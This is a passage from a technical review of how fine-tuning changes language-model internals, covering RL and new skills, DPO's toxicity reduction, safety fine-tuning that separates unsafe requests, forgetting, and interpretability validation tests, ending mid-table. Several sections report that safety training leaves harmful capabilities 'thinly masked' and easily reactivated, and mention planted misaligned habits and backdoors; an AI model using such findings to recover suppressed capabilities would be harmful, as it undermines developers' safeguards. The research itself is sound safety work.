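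However, a falling average doesn't show that RL added nothing, because losses on some problems can outweigh gains on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems that a base model could not solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during RL, but as training continued, losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level on both benchmarks, while training on easier problems could lower it.

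*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides the most striking evidence that fine-tuning can build a new behaviour. It used families of artificial programming problems that pretrained models failed on every one of many attempts. During RL, the reward stayed close to zero for a long time, then accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100%. RL can't have produced this rise just by making an already common solution slightly more common. But failing every attempt doesn't prove that a model has no chance of succeeding. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts would fail 256 attempts in a row more than 99% of the time, and a single success could give RL a solution to reinforce.

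*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) used circuit analysis to show that specialised attention heads emerge during reasoning training. SFT kept adding stable heads, whereas GRPO activated relatively few and later dropped many of them. But a head that is new to a circuit need not perform a new computation. In Prakash and colleagues' entity-tracking study, many of the heads that joined the circuit after fine-tuning seem to have helped the base model too.

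#### New combinations of old skills

Many disputed cases involve combining skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a game in which a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target value. After RL, models could handle more numbers than in training and build expressions with structures they had not practised. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined mathematics problems into chains, so that solving one problem required the answer to another. A four-billion-parameter model trained on chains of two scored 69% on chains of three, compared with 40% after ordinary RL. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78%, compared with 58% after ordinary RL.

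Other experiments found limits. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended a model's ability from solving two-part chains of algebra problems to solving chains of three to five parts, but only if earlier SFT had included some two-part chains. Without them, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained with RL on two separate mathematical skills usually failed when a problem needed both. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

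Whether a new combination counts as a new ability depends on what "already there" means. The four-neuron network described earlier could compute an absolute value as soon as someone switched off two of its neurons, but it had not computed one before. Similarly, a model may have every skill a problem requires and still lack the computation that passes the result of one skill to the next. RL may then have to build that link, even if the skills it connects already exist.

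We can't tell from behaviour alone which of these happened in the programming experiments. A more informative test would take the model from just after its sudden improvement and look for a small change, such as a few steering vectors or some unrelated text in the prompt, that makes the base model solve the same problems. Finding such a change would suggest that the base model already had the method, but not finding one would be harder to interpret, because the search might have missed it.

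## When a behaviour disappears, has the computation been removed or bypassed?

Fine-tuning can also make a behaviour disappear, either on purpose or as a side effect. For example, a model may stop producing insults, or a model that could count one letter may now count only another. The loss can look complete even when nearly everything behind the behaviour is still in the weights, as when changing a single number destroyed a model's ability to use German. The most detailed studies found that the old computation usually survives. They disagree about whether it is kept out of the output by a few neurons late in the network, a small shift spread over many layers, or an update that acts almost only on certain requests.

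### A wrapper around an old ability

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied models small enough for the researchers to know what the models could do. They pretrained a transformer with about three million parameters on strings of letters and questions about them, such as how many times "a" occurs in the last 40 positions, and then fine-tuned it to count "b".

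The fine-tuning strings could contain a shortcut, because the researchers arranged for "b" to occur exactly once more than "a". A model that can count "a"s can then get the number of "b"s by adding 1. With four "a"s, the shortcut always gives 5, which is right if there are five "b"s but wrong if there are seven.

Whether the model used the shortcut depended on its pretraining. If only 0.1% of the counting questions had been about "b", the fine-tuned model did well on strings with the shortcut and badly on others. If 30% had been about "b", it learned to count "b" properly even when most of the fine-tuning strings contained the shortcut.

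Jain and colleagues call a step like "add 1" a wrapper, meaning a small, localised change on top of an ability that stays almost the same. To find it, they searched for the neurons whose deletion most improved the model's counting of "a". After fine-tuning at a low learning rate (a hundredth of the rate in pretraining), deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old skill and made the new one worse. So few deletions are unlikely to produce a working counter by luck, although deleting parts of a network can in principle create a computation, as the masks over random weights showed. Linear classifiers trained on each layer's output could also still predict the number of "a"s, and their accuracy rose through the layers much as it had before fine-tuning.

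The model still counts occurrences of "a", and its new answer depends on that count. It therefore reuses the old computation rather than bypassing it, and the wrapper changes the output.

The evidence from further training is less clear. When the researchers trained the models to count "a" again, those that had seen plenty of questions about "b" in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had relied on the shortcut took about 3,000. A comparison model, which had first learned to count "b" and was being fine-tuned on "a" for the first time, needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The models regained the old skill faster than the comparison model learned a new one, but the advantage was smallest in the models with the wrapper.

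The team also tested language models trained on a set of simple children's stories called TinyStories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing stories with a twist, then trained them to write twists again. In the two runs where the fine-tuning had worked best, a classifier found a twist in 12% of the stories, the same share as for a model pretrained without twists. After 300 steps of retraining, the share was 69% and 81% in these runs and 44% in the comparison model. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only 16 stories. The prediction error is firmer evidence, because the fine-tuned models' error fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

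Fine-tuning sometimes damaged the old ability. With a learning rate ten times as high, the classifiers could no longer fully recover the count of "a" from models that had rarely seen questions about "b". Jain and colleagues chose low learning rates because developers commonly use them, so their conclusion that fine-tuning rarely alters an ability applies mainly to fine-tuning at those rates.

### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

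Lee and colleagues studied a more natural case, in which DPO taught GPT2-medium to avoid toxic language. They first trained a linear classifier to distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones using the last layer's residual stream. The classifier's weights form a direction in that stream, and the team picked the 128 neurons whose value vectors aligned most closely with it. Many of these vectors raise the probability of swear words and insults.

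DPO then lowered the model's average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights barely changed, even in the toxic neurons (their cosine similarity to the original weights was above 0.99), but these neurons' activations fell.

Lee and colleagues traced this to the neurons' input. The residual stream had shifted before it reached a toxic neuron, in much the same direction from prompt to prompt. This shift, which they call an offset, lowers the match between the stream and the neuron's key vector, so the neuron activates less.

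The offset must come from changes in earlier layers. Most of the value vectors in those layers had moved in the opposite direction to the offset, although one would expect them to have moved with it.

#### Why the value vectors move the other way

The explanation is GPT-2's activation function, GELU, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For large positive inputs it behaves like ReLU, but for moderately negative ones it gives a small negative number where ReLU gives zero. For example, it turns −0.25 into −0.10. Most neurons are inactive on any given token, and their activations are mostly small negative numbers like this. A neuron with a negative activation subtracts a multiple of its value vector from the residual stream, so changing the vector in one direction shifts the stream in the opposite direction.

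Suppose that 1,000 inactive neurons in the earlier layers each have an activation of −0.10, and that DPO moves each of their value vectors by 0.01 against a direction d. Each neuron then adds

(−0.10) × (−0.01) = 0.001

along d, and together they add 1. Now take a toxic neuron in a later layer whose input falls by 1 when the stream moves by 1 along d. If its input was 0.8, it is now −0.2, and its activation drops from 0.63 to −0.08. The neuron has gone quiet although nobody touched its weights. The earlier value vectors hardly changed either. If they have length 1 and are at right angles to d, each keeps a cosine of 0.99995 with its old version.

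With relu, the 1,000 inactive neurons would have contributed nothing, so moving their value vectors would have had no effect on this token. When one of them fires on other text with an activation of, say, 2, its changed vector adds only −0.02 along d. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is how DPO preserves ordinary language. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 21.7 to 23.3 (lower perplexity means better prediction).

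Most neurons are inactive on most texts, so an offset built from inactive neurons should be present on most texts, toxic or not, and should act much like a constant vector. Lee and colleagues therefore ask whether training only the model's bias terms could have the same effect, but they leave the question open.

They also restored the old behaviour, which confirms that the model had kept the ability to produce toxic text. But this doesn't show that DPO reduced toxicity *by* quieting the toxic neurons. As the offset continues along the residual stream, it also changes the input of every other neuron on the way, and at the output it could directly make toxic words less likely.

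### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much of the reduction comes from the toxic neurons. Lee is a co-author, so the paper partly corrects his own earlier account. They applied DPO to GPT2-medium and three larger models. Then, in each original model, they fixed the activations of the 256 neurons closest to the toxicity direction at their average values after DPO. If quieting these neurons were the main mechanism, the original model's toxicity should have fallen almost to the DPO model's level.

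The patch achieved only 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT2-medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. Yang and colleagues scored toxicity with a different classifier from the one in the earlier study, but they used it for both the patch and DPO, so it can't explain the gap between them.

The rest of the effect comes from small changes in activation across the whole network. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation times the component of its value vector along the toxicity direction. Both the activation and the component can be positive or negative, and neurons with a positive component are called "toxic" and those with a negative one "anti-toxic". DPO can therefore lower a neuron's contribution in four ways, illustrated below with components of 0.5 and −0.5.

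| Value vector | Activation before and after DPO | Contribution before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 2.00 → 1.90 | 1.00 → 0.95 |
| Toxic | −0.10 → −0.12 | −0.05 → −0.06 |
| Anti-toxic | 2.00 → 2.10 | −1.00 → −1.05 |
| Anti-toxic | −0.10 → −0.08 | 0.05 → 0.04 |

These are the four neuron groups of the paper. The original account considered only neurons of the kind in the first row. Yang and colleagues patched the groups one after another and measured toxicity each time. Expressed as a share of DPO's own reduction, their scores come to:

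| Neurons patched | GPT2-medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, positive activation | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| The same, plus anti-toxic with negative activation | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| The same, plus toxic with negative activation | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| All four groups | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

Patching all four groups comes close to DPO's effect in two models and exceeds it in the other two. This is not very surprising, because the groups by definition contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, which is between 52% and 58% of all neurons. The patch leaves out the neurons whose contributions rose, which Yang and colleagues say is probably why it can exceed DPO's effect. The four groups come from sorting neurons by two signs, and the experiment provides no evidence that each group is a separate mechanism. The patch also lowered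 text quality somewhat. In GPT2-medium, a score for word overlap with real Wikipedia text fell from 0.193 to 0.170 with the patch, compared with 0.195 after DPO.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues made the activations of 55% of the neurons in each category of the original models 1% larger or smaller, whichever lowered toxicity. They chose the neurons by their alignment with the toxicity direction, without using the DPO model. In effect, each chosen neuron received a fixed gain of 0.99 or 1.01, which connects this experiment with learned gains. Toxicity fell at least as far as under DPO in all four models, again with some loss in word overlap. Rescaling existing activations was therefore enough to produce the new behaviour, although this doesn't prove that DPO works the same way.

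#### What is left of the bypass

DPO bypasses the toxic neurons, as the original account held, but this explains at most about a quarter of the drop in toxicity. The rest comes from slight changes in the strength of computations that otherwise stay nearly the same, and these changes add up. This is closer to suppression, though the model doesn't cancel the old behaviour in any single place. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful capabilities as "thinly masked".

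This analysis depends on using a single direction for toxicity. When the team tried three directions in GPT2-medium, each linked to a different kind of toxic word, most value vectors were toxic along one and anti-toxic along another, so the four groups no longer separated cleanly. Using several directions might therefore change how the neurons are labelled, but it would not change the total effect of the patches.

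### An update that separates unsafe requests from safe ones

A model can avoid swear words in almost any text, but to refuse harmful requests it has to treat some inputs differently from others. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, built an artificial version of this problem. Each input combined a task with something to apply it to, as in "design a bicycle" or "design a bomb", and neither half was unsafe by itself. The models learned to carry out safe requests and to answer unsafe ones with a fixed token that stood for refusal.

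The team compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning. Unlearning here means training the model to make the refusal more likely and the old answer less likely. All three methods separated the activations for safe and unsafe inputs into clusters, especially in the later layers. The clusters were farther apart after DPO and unlearning than after supervised fine-tuning. Chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 had similar clusters.

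To explain the clusters, they examined ΔW, the update to the first matrix of the feed-forward layers in the last two blocks of the transformer. This matrix computes the neurons' inputs. The output of ΔW lay mainly along directions that the old matrix couldn't produce, and ΔW responded far more to unsafe inputs than to safe ones.

For example, suppose the old matrix W turns an input (p, q) into (p, q, 0), where q is 1 for unsafe requests and 0 for safe ones. The update adds 2q to the third output. A safe input (1, 0) still gives (1, 0, 0), but an unsafe input (1, 1) now gives (1, 1, 2) instead of (1, 1, 0). Later layers can use the third number to trigger a refusal. The directions perpendicular to every output of W form the null space of its transpose, Wᵀ, which is why the paper describes the update as projecting unsafe inputs into a null space.

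In this example the first two outputs are the same as before, so the update has erased nothing at this step. A real network then applies a non-linear function to each neuron, which can mix the old and new parts. The study explains how a model comes to treat a request as unsafe, but it did not test whether later layers still carry out the unsafe task internally.

The overlap with the null space also needs a baseline. In the standard transformer design, this matrix has four times as many outputs as inputs, so at least three quarters of the output dimensions lie outside its range. A random direction would therefore have about 87% of its length in the null space. Jain and colleagues did include a useful control, a model fine-tuned in the usual way to follow instructions, whose update lay much less in the null space than the safety updates did.

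An intervention supports the account. If W is the old matrix, the team replaced it with

W + αΔW

and varied α. Going from 0 to 1 mainly changed the behaviour on unsafe inputs and left the safe ones nearly alone. Going beyond 1 made the supervised model refuse more reliably, with no loss on safe requests. The update therefore does act selectively, at least on inputs like those in the tests.

### Does the KL penalty explain the difference?

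The three accounts describe a localised wrapper, a distributed offset and a selective projection. Lee and colleagues conjecture that a KL penalty, which discourages the new predictions from moving far from the old, explains why they found a distributed offset instead of a localised wrapper. DPO's comparison with the starting model acts as such a penalty. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty, so they suggest that it can make large changes in a few places, while DPO has to spread small changes over all layers.

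The conjecture has a gap, because a KL penalty applies to the model's outputs, not its weights. On the one-neuron model's training input, the penalty would be the same for removal, bypass and cancellation. It could favour one of them only if it were also computed on other inputs where their outputs differ.

The available evidence doesn't favour the conjecture either. In the work on safe and unsafe requests, unlearning and supervised fine-tuning produced the same kind of projection as DPO, even though neither objective contained a KL term. But that study mostly examined updates in the last two blocks, so it provides little evidence about how evenly the changes spread across the layers.

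Mukherjee and colleagues looked at all layers and found that the changes under DPO were spread almost evenly among them. But they attribute the small number of changed weights mostly to training on text that the model might have written itself, and report that KL penalties have little effect on it. Two preference-tuning methods without a KL term, ORPO and SimPO, left 77% and 87% of the weights unchanged, compared with 81% and 95% in two DPO models. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. These counts come from different models and depend on the cut-off for counting a weight as unchanged. Still, changes to most of the weights would be surprising if supervised fine-tuning affected only a few places in the model, though a few of the changed weights might account for most of the change in behaviour.

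The most direct test so far, in *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026), added the missing KL term to supervised fine-tuning. The paper fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to show one of three demographic biases when answering medical questions, to create test cases for auditing tools. DPO preserved the model's medical accuracy better than supervised fine-tuning did, by 0.09 to 0.12 on a scale where 1 is the original model's level. Wang, Bau and Wallace had suspected that the KL term explained the difference, but adding a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning changed the score by only +0.015, +0.002 and −0.009 for the three biases. The comparison used one penalty strength and at most three successful models per bias for each version of supervised fine-tuning. It also measured which abilities the models kept, not where their weights had changed, so it is only indirect evidence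 about the conjecture.

The offset may follow from how DPO compares answers. *MetaSteer* (2026) sets out an argument by Raina and colleagues that starts from the last hidden state, h. For a preferred token and a rejected one, with output vectors e₊ and e₋, the difference in log-probability is

h · (e₊ − e₋).

The quickest way to increase this is to move h along e₊ − e₋, whatever the prompt. For example, if e₊ is (1, 0) and e₋ is (0, 1), training pushes every hidden state in the direction (1, −1). When many training pairs share a contrast, such as polite against rude, these pushes should mostly point the same way and add up to an offset in one fixed direction, with or without a KL penalty. The argument is exact only for a single pair of tokens and approximate for the whole model. It doesn't show which layers' weights produce the shift.

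The experiments differ in many other ways too. The wrapper appeared in a tiny model whose training data contained a deliberate shortcut that a few neurons were enough to exploit, whereas making a language model polite in every context is a broader change. The methods of analysis also matter. Pruning is used to find the few neurons that most interfere with an old skill, while adding up contributions along one direction assigns a small share of the effect to each of thousands of neurons. SVD of the same update would describe it as a handful of directions. A single update could fit all three descriptions. Testing this would require fine-tuning one model on one dataset with and without the KL term, then applying all three analyses to each result.

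### How long the old computation survives

Whether a computation is still there can also depend on when researchers look for it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar. In one version, every symbol could expand in six equivalent ways, like a word with six synonyms. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only three of the six.

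The models soon stopped producing the other three expansions. To test whether the models could still interpret them, the team replaced a permitted expansion earlier in the sequence with a deleted one of the same meaning. At first the swap hardly changed the hidden state, and the models could still use the deleted expansion to predict what came next. This ability also faded, but only after orders of magnitude more training.

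Luo and colleagues explain the delay by the difference between steady and random weight updates. Adam, the training algorithm they used, changes each weight by about the learning rate η at every step, regardless of the gradient's size. After t steps, a weight has moved about ηt if all the steps go in the same direction, but only about η√t if their signs are random. Covering a distance D therefore takes D/η steps in the first case and (D/η)² in the second. With D = 0.01 and η = 0.0001, that is 100 steps versus 10,000. With a learning rate ten times lower, it is 1,000 versus 1,000,000.

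The experiments matched this pattern. Across three values of the learning rate η, the time until the models stopped producing the deleted expansions varied with 1/η, and the time until they lost the underlying representations varied with 1/η². The representations faded just as quickly when the training objective was changed to stop lowering the probability of tokens that were already improbable enough. The slow loss is therefore a side effect of noise in training, not of continued pressure against the old behaviour.

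This may help explain why the wrapper experiments found the old ability more intact at low learning rates. It also separates two kinds of restraint that are easy to confuse in the debate about KL. Luo and colleagues could delay or prevent the loss by penalising distance from the pretrained *weights*. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls all weights towards zero, could make the loss happen sooner.

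They found a similar sequence in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French well before the hundredth step, while its internal representations of French deteriorated only afterwards. The model recovered French immediately if French returned to the training data before that point, but relearned it much less well if French returned later. In code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the same separation appeared only in some of the tests. All of these experiments narrowed the training data without teaching anything that contradicted the earlier data, so they don't cover every kind of fine-tuning.

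The early period is the practical problem for a developer who wants a behaviour gone, because the outputs already look right. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow planted hints to wrong answers, then tried to remove the habit. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model, supervised fine-tuning reduced it from 70% of relevant questions to 6%. They then continued training the repaired models, partly on unrelated reasoning data, to see whether the habit returned. Supervised fine-tuning often left it easy to reactivate. The repair usually lasted longer with a form of RL that also started the model from half-finished bad answers and rewarded it for recovering. But in a smaller Qwen model, supervised fine-tuning held up better against large amounts of retraining on the original bad examples.

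In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tested several methods for removing knowledge, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge in models with up to 8 billion parameters, and found that none removed an ability both selectively and durably. Some models that refused direct questions could still pick out the true answer when asked to rank candidates or to reply yes or no. When the researchers gradually damaged a model's ability to program in Perl by editing a single layer, eight training examples were enough to recover at least half of the lost performance. Edits across many layers made performance collapse so suddenly that the researchers could not reliably stop in time.

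## How can a reading of reuse or bypass be checked?

A plausible reading of reuse or bypass can be wrong, or it can be incomplete, as the toxic-neuron account of DPO is. This can happen because weights can connect components that never act together, because several circuits can explain the same behaviour equally well, or because a network can compensate for a part that an experimenter removes. Each problem undermines only some claims about reuse and bypass.

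### Weights between components that never act together

A transformer usually represents far more features (patterns in its input) than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. As a result, a component that reads one feature also picks up a little of others.

Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions, as directions 120° apart. If the columns of W are these directions, the connections between the features are the entries of WᵀW, as in a 2025 toy model from Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Each feature has a connection of 1 to itself and −0.5 to each of the others. Each output then passes through a relu. If only the second feature is present, the first output receives −0.5, which relu turns into 0, so the connection has no effect. If the first two features are both present, the same connection lowers the first output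 from the correct value of 1 to 0.5. The weight alone doesn't show which of these happens on real data.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for such connections in a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text and code. They call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They rewrote the model, which had 2.9 million weights, as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and possible next tokens, and scored these connections in two ways.

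*Effectiveness* is how much a connection changes the model's predictions. If a lists what the connection adds to each possible next token's score, and p lists the tokens' probabilities, then

effectiveness = ½ · average over texts of Var_p(a),

where Var_p is the variance under those probabilities. For a connection that adds w to the score of a single token with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p)w². Adding 2 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 gives an effectiveness of 0.0002, while adding only 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.3 gives 0.026, about 130 times as much. A large weight can thus have almost no effect if the token it favours is never plausible at that point.

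*Helpfulness* is how much the model's prediction error rises, on average, when the researchers remove the connection. It is negative for harmful connections.

In one example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The largest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection is harmful, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective connections from "IN". Ranking the connections by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, both sensible continuations.

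Elsewhere, the size of a connection was sometimes a good guide. The largest connections from a feature for Chinese text were helpful, favouring the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But the largest connections from a feature for French word endings led to Arabic script. A token's position reached another feature, which responds to line breaks, by two routes that almost cancelled out, so that feature depended on position less than it first seemed to.

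Across the whole model, helpful and harmful connections came in all sizes. The prediction error was about 3.3 at the end of training. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised it by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, but moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. Filtering also leaves far too many connections to read, because about 48% of those in a random sample helped on average.

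The study didn't examine fine-tuning, but a weight update acts through the same crowded residual stream. A large entry in ΔW, or a close match between a new output direction and an old neuron's input direction, therefore doesn't show that any interaction occurs on real text. Measures computed without running the model, such as the amplification factor in the original LoRA paper, can suggest interactions that don't occur. Turner, Wu and Batson expect similar interference between the pieces produced by parameter decomposition, so that method doesn't avoid the problem either.

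Claims based on ablation or on activations from real text are much safer, because the data already determine which connections matter. Measuring helpfulness for every connection took too much compute even for this tiny model, but effectiveness takes less, and one could use it to rank the parts of a weight update.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual criteria for a good mechanistic explanation lead to only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits gave the right answer on all inputs when run alone. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of about 536 interpretations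 that fitted each one.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. There are several ways to compute XOR, for example as "at least one input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' values with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to match them to the network. Interventions alone therefore don't guarantee a unique explanation.

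Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic tasks at once lowered the number, at least up to four tasks. These counts may exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if they differ only by a connection that does nothing. XOR also has just four possible inputs, so it rules out far fewer rival explanations than a language task does. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why.

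The result undermines claims to have found *the* circuit for a behaviour, as well as claims that a fine-tuned model uses a new mechanism when the only evidence is a different circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows that different circuits can reflect the same mechanism in language models. It extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in the text, using rare tokens for some and common tokens for others. The circuits had different edges, but edges found with one kind of token also worked for other kinds. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

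Running two circuits under each other's conditions compares them better than counting the edges they share. For fine-tuning, this means running the base model's circuit in the fine-tuned model and vice versa, as Prakash and colleagues did with Llama and Goat. The test should keep only the edges in the circuit. When *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept every outgoing connection of the selected components, accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points, which hid the differences between circuits.

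Researchers can also remove a circuit and search for a replacement. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models with circuits for animacy, roughly the distinction between living and non-living things, and found no strong, compact replacement. The search could still have missed a backup spread over many edges.

Méloux and colleagues also discuss a pragmatic reply, that an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour and need not be unique. This works as long as the rival explanations give the same prediction where it matters. When one explanation includes an old component and another leaves it out, they give different predictions about removing it, so the experiment can decide between them. If removing the component from the whole model destroys the new behaviour, the behaviour needs that component, even if an analyst could propose many different circuits.

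### When the network makes up for a missing part

Ablation can also mislead because later components may compensate for what the experimenter removes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter language model, using factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They compared each layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the score of the predicted word, with its total effect, which is how far that score falls when the layer is ablated and later layers run on the changed activations.

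For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation also deprives later layers of information. After the team ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading word's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the loss, so a layer that directly added 1.0 to the score would seem to add only about 0.3.

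*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its predictions. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream vector, and rescaling then enlarges everything that remains. If the length falls from 10 to 9.8, a score of 15 contributed by the rest of the model grows by about 0.3.

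Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablated the three main heads that write the right name in the GPT-2 circuit for John, Mary and the drink. The model's preference for that name fell by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads made up for the loss. Ablating the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Someone who removed only the three main heads from a fine-tuned model could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model had bypassed them.

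To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of ablating each head twice, once with the main heads present and once without them, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

#### Do backups switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that backups don't switch on when something breaks. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found that one or two neurons in each model carried more than half of the verdict. They then changed the strength λ of these neurons' signal in steps. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it is reversed. The contribution of a later unit to the verdict followed a straight line:

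E(λ) = b + γλ.

For example, if b is 1 and γ is −3, the unit contributes −2 when the signal is at normal strength, 1 when it is removed and 4 when it is reversed. An experimenter who compared only the intact and ablated models would see the unit start to support the verdict and might call it a backup, even though it responds to the signal in the same way throughout.

Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. The researchers chose units whose outputs favour or suppress words about truth, so these proportions may not hold for other units. The evidence comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer, though seven of the ten heads they could test in the John and Mary circuit also followed a line. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's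 estimate, so its role seems to vary with the task and the measure.

On either account, a small ablation effect doesn't prove that a fine-tuned model bypasses a component. An effect that shrinks after fine-tuning doesn't prove it either, because training may have strengthened a backup. A large and specific loss after ablation is still evidence that the model uses the component, because compensation is usually incomplete. Self-repair also doesn't invalidate a finding that a ReLU neuron has stopped firing on the relevant inputs, because that finding comes from the intact model. Evidence for a bypass should therefore include the component's activation in the intact model and the effect of ablating the component together with its likely backups.

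### Six tests and the errors they catch

**Random components.** If removing any eight heads would break a behaviour, then breaking it by removing eight selected heads is little evidence that those heads are special. The basic control is to remove random sets of the same size. For overlap between circuits, the control is the overlap expected by chance. Matching the size may not be enough, because some heads matter more than others for everything. Gong and colleagues therefore searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the real set in damage done, change to the output and depth in the model. When these sets were removed, the search for backups did no better than chance.

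**Necessity.** A component can be active, or change during fine-tuning, without contributing to the new behaviour. Ablating it in the fine-tuned model tests whether it contributes, provided that the experimenter also checks whether other components take over its role and whether the ablation damages unrelated behaviour. Masiak and colleagues require a backdoor to disappear on every test prompt, so they can't adjust the threshold for success afterwards. They also prevent the next-strongest adapter units from replacing the ones they remove.

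The replacement value matters too. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on a matching false one. Setting it to 4, halfway between the two, removes the distinction, whereas setting it to 0 pushes it below its value for the false statement.

An explanation can identify parts that matter and still omit most of the mechanism. A **sufficiency** test checks for this by running the model with only those parts, or by making only the proposed change in the base model, and measuring how much of the new behaviour appears. This kind of test showed that the toxic-neuron account was incomplete. Passing is stronger evidence when the set of parts is small, because the whole model always passes.

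A component may behave differently after fine-tuning only because its input has changed. Copying the component's weights from one model to the other tests whether the change is in the component itself. Copying its activations doesn't test this, as the patches from Goat into Llama showed. The work on caving to a hint used weight copying to rule out changes in six heads as the cause.

Running the same ablation separately in both models is not a substitute, because similar results can suggest the same mechanism even when the most effective layer differs. *Many Biases, One Circuit* removed the hint's influence from one attention layer at a time. The most effective layer was the same in only three of the five pairs of models, although it accounted for similar average shares of the changed answers, 51% in base models and 54% in aligned ones.

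**Unfamiliar inputs.** An explanation may fit only the prompts that researchers used to find it. To check, they should predict the model's behavior on different inputs before running it, preferably inputs for which rival explanations predict different results, as bypass and cancellation did in the one-neuron example for inputs below 1. In a mild version of this test, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at three signal strengths and then predicted the response at two others, with a median error of 9% of the response's range. Those two strengths lay between the original three, so the result doesn't show that the lines would hold for another task.

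**Planted mechanisms.** Testing a search method on a model with a known mechanism can expose answers that are convincing but wrong. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to use a memorised rule after another. Ablations confirmed that copying and the memorised rule relied on different components in six of the models, and the circuit comparison then detected the difference. This makes the method's finding of no such difference between rare and common tokens more credible. But planted mechanisms may be easier to find than those that ordinary training produces.

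### How the methods have done so far

In the table, "mixed" means some results supported the claims and others didn't, or that a claim passed only in part. "Not faced" means none of the experiments described so far was a test of that kind.

| Method | Random components | Necessity | Sufficiency | Transplant | Unfamiliar inputs | Planted mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | Mixed | Mixed | Passed | Passed | Mixed | Mixed |
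| Gates | Mixed | Not faced | Not faced | Not faced | Failed | Not faced |
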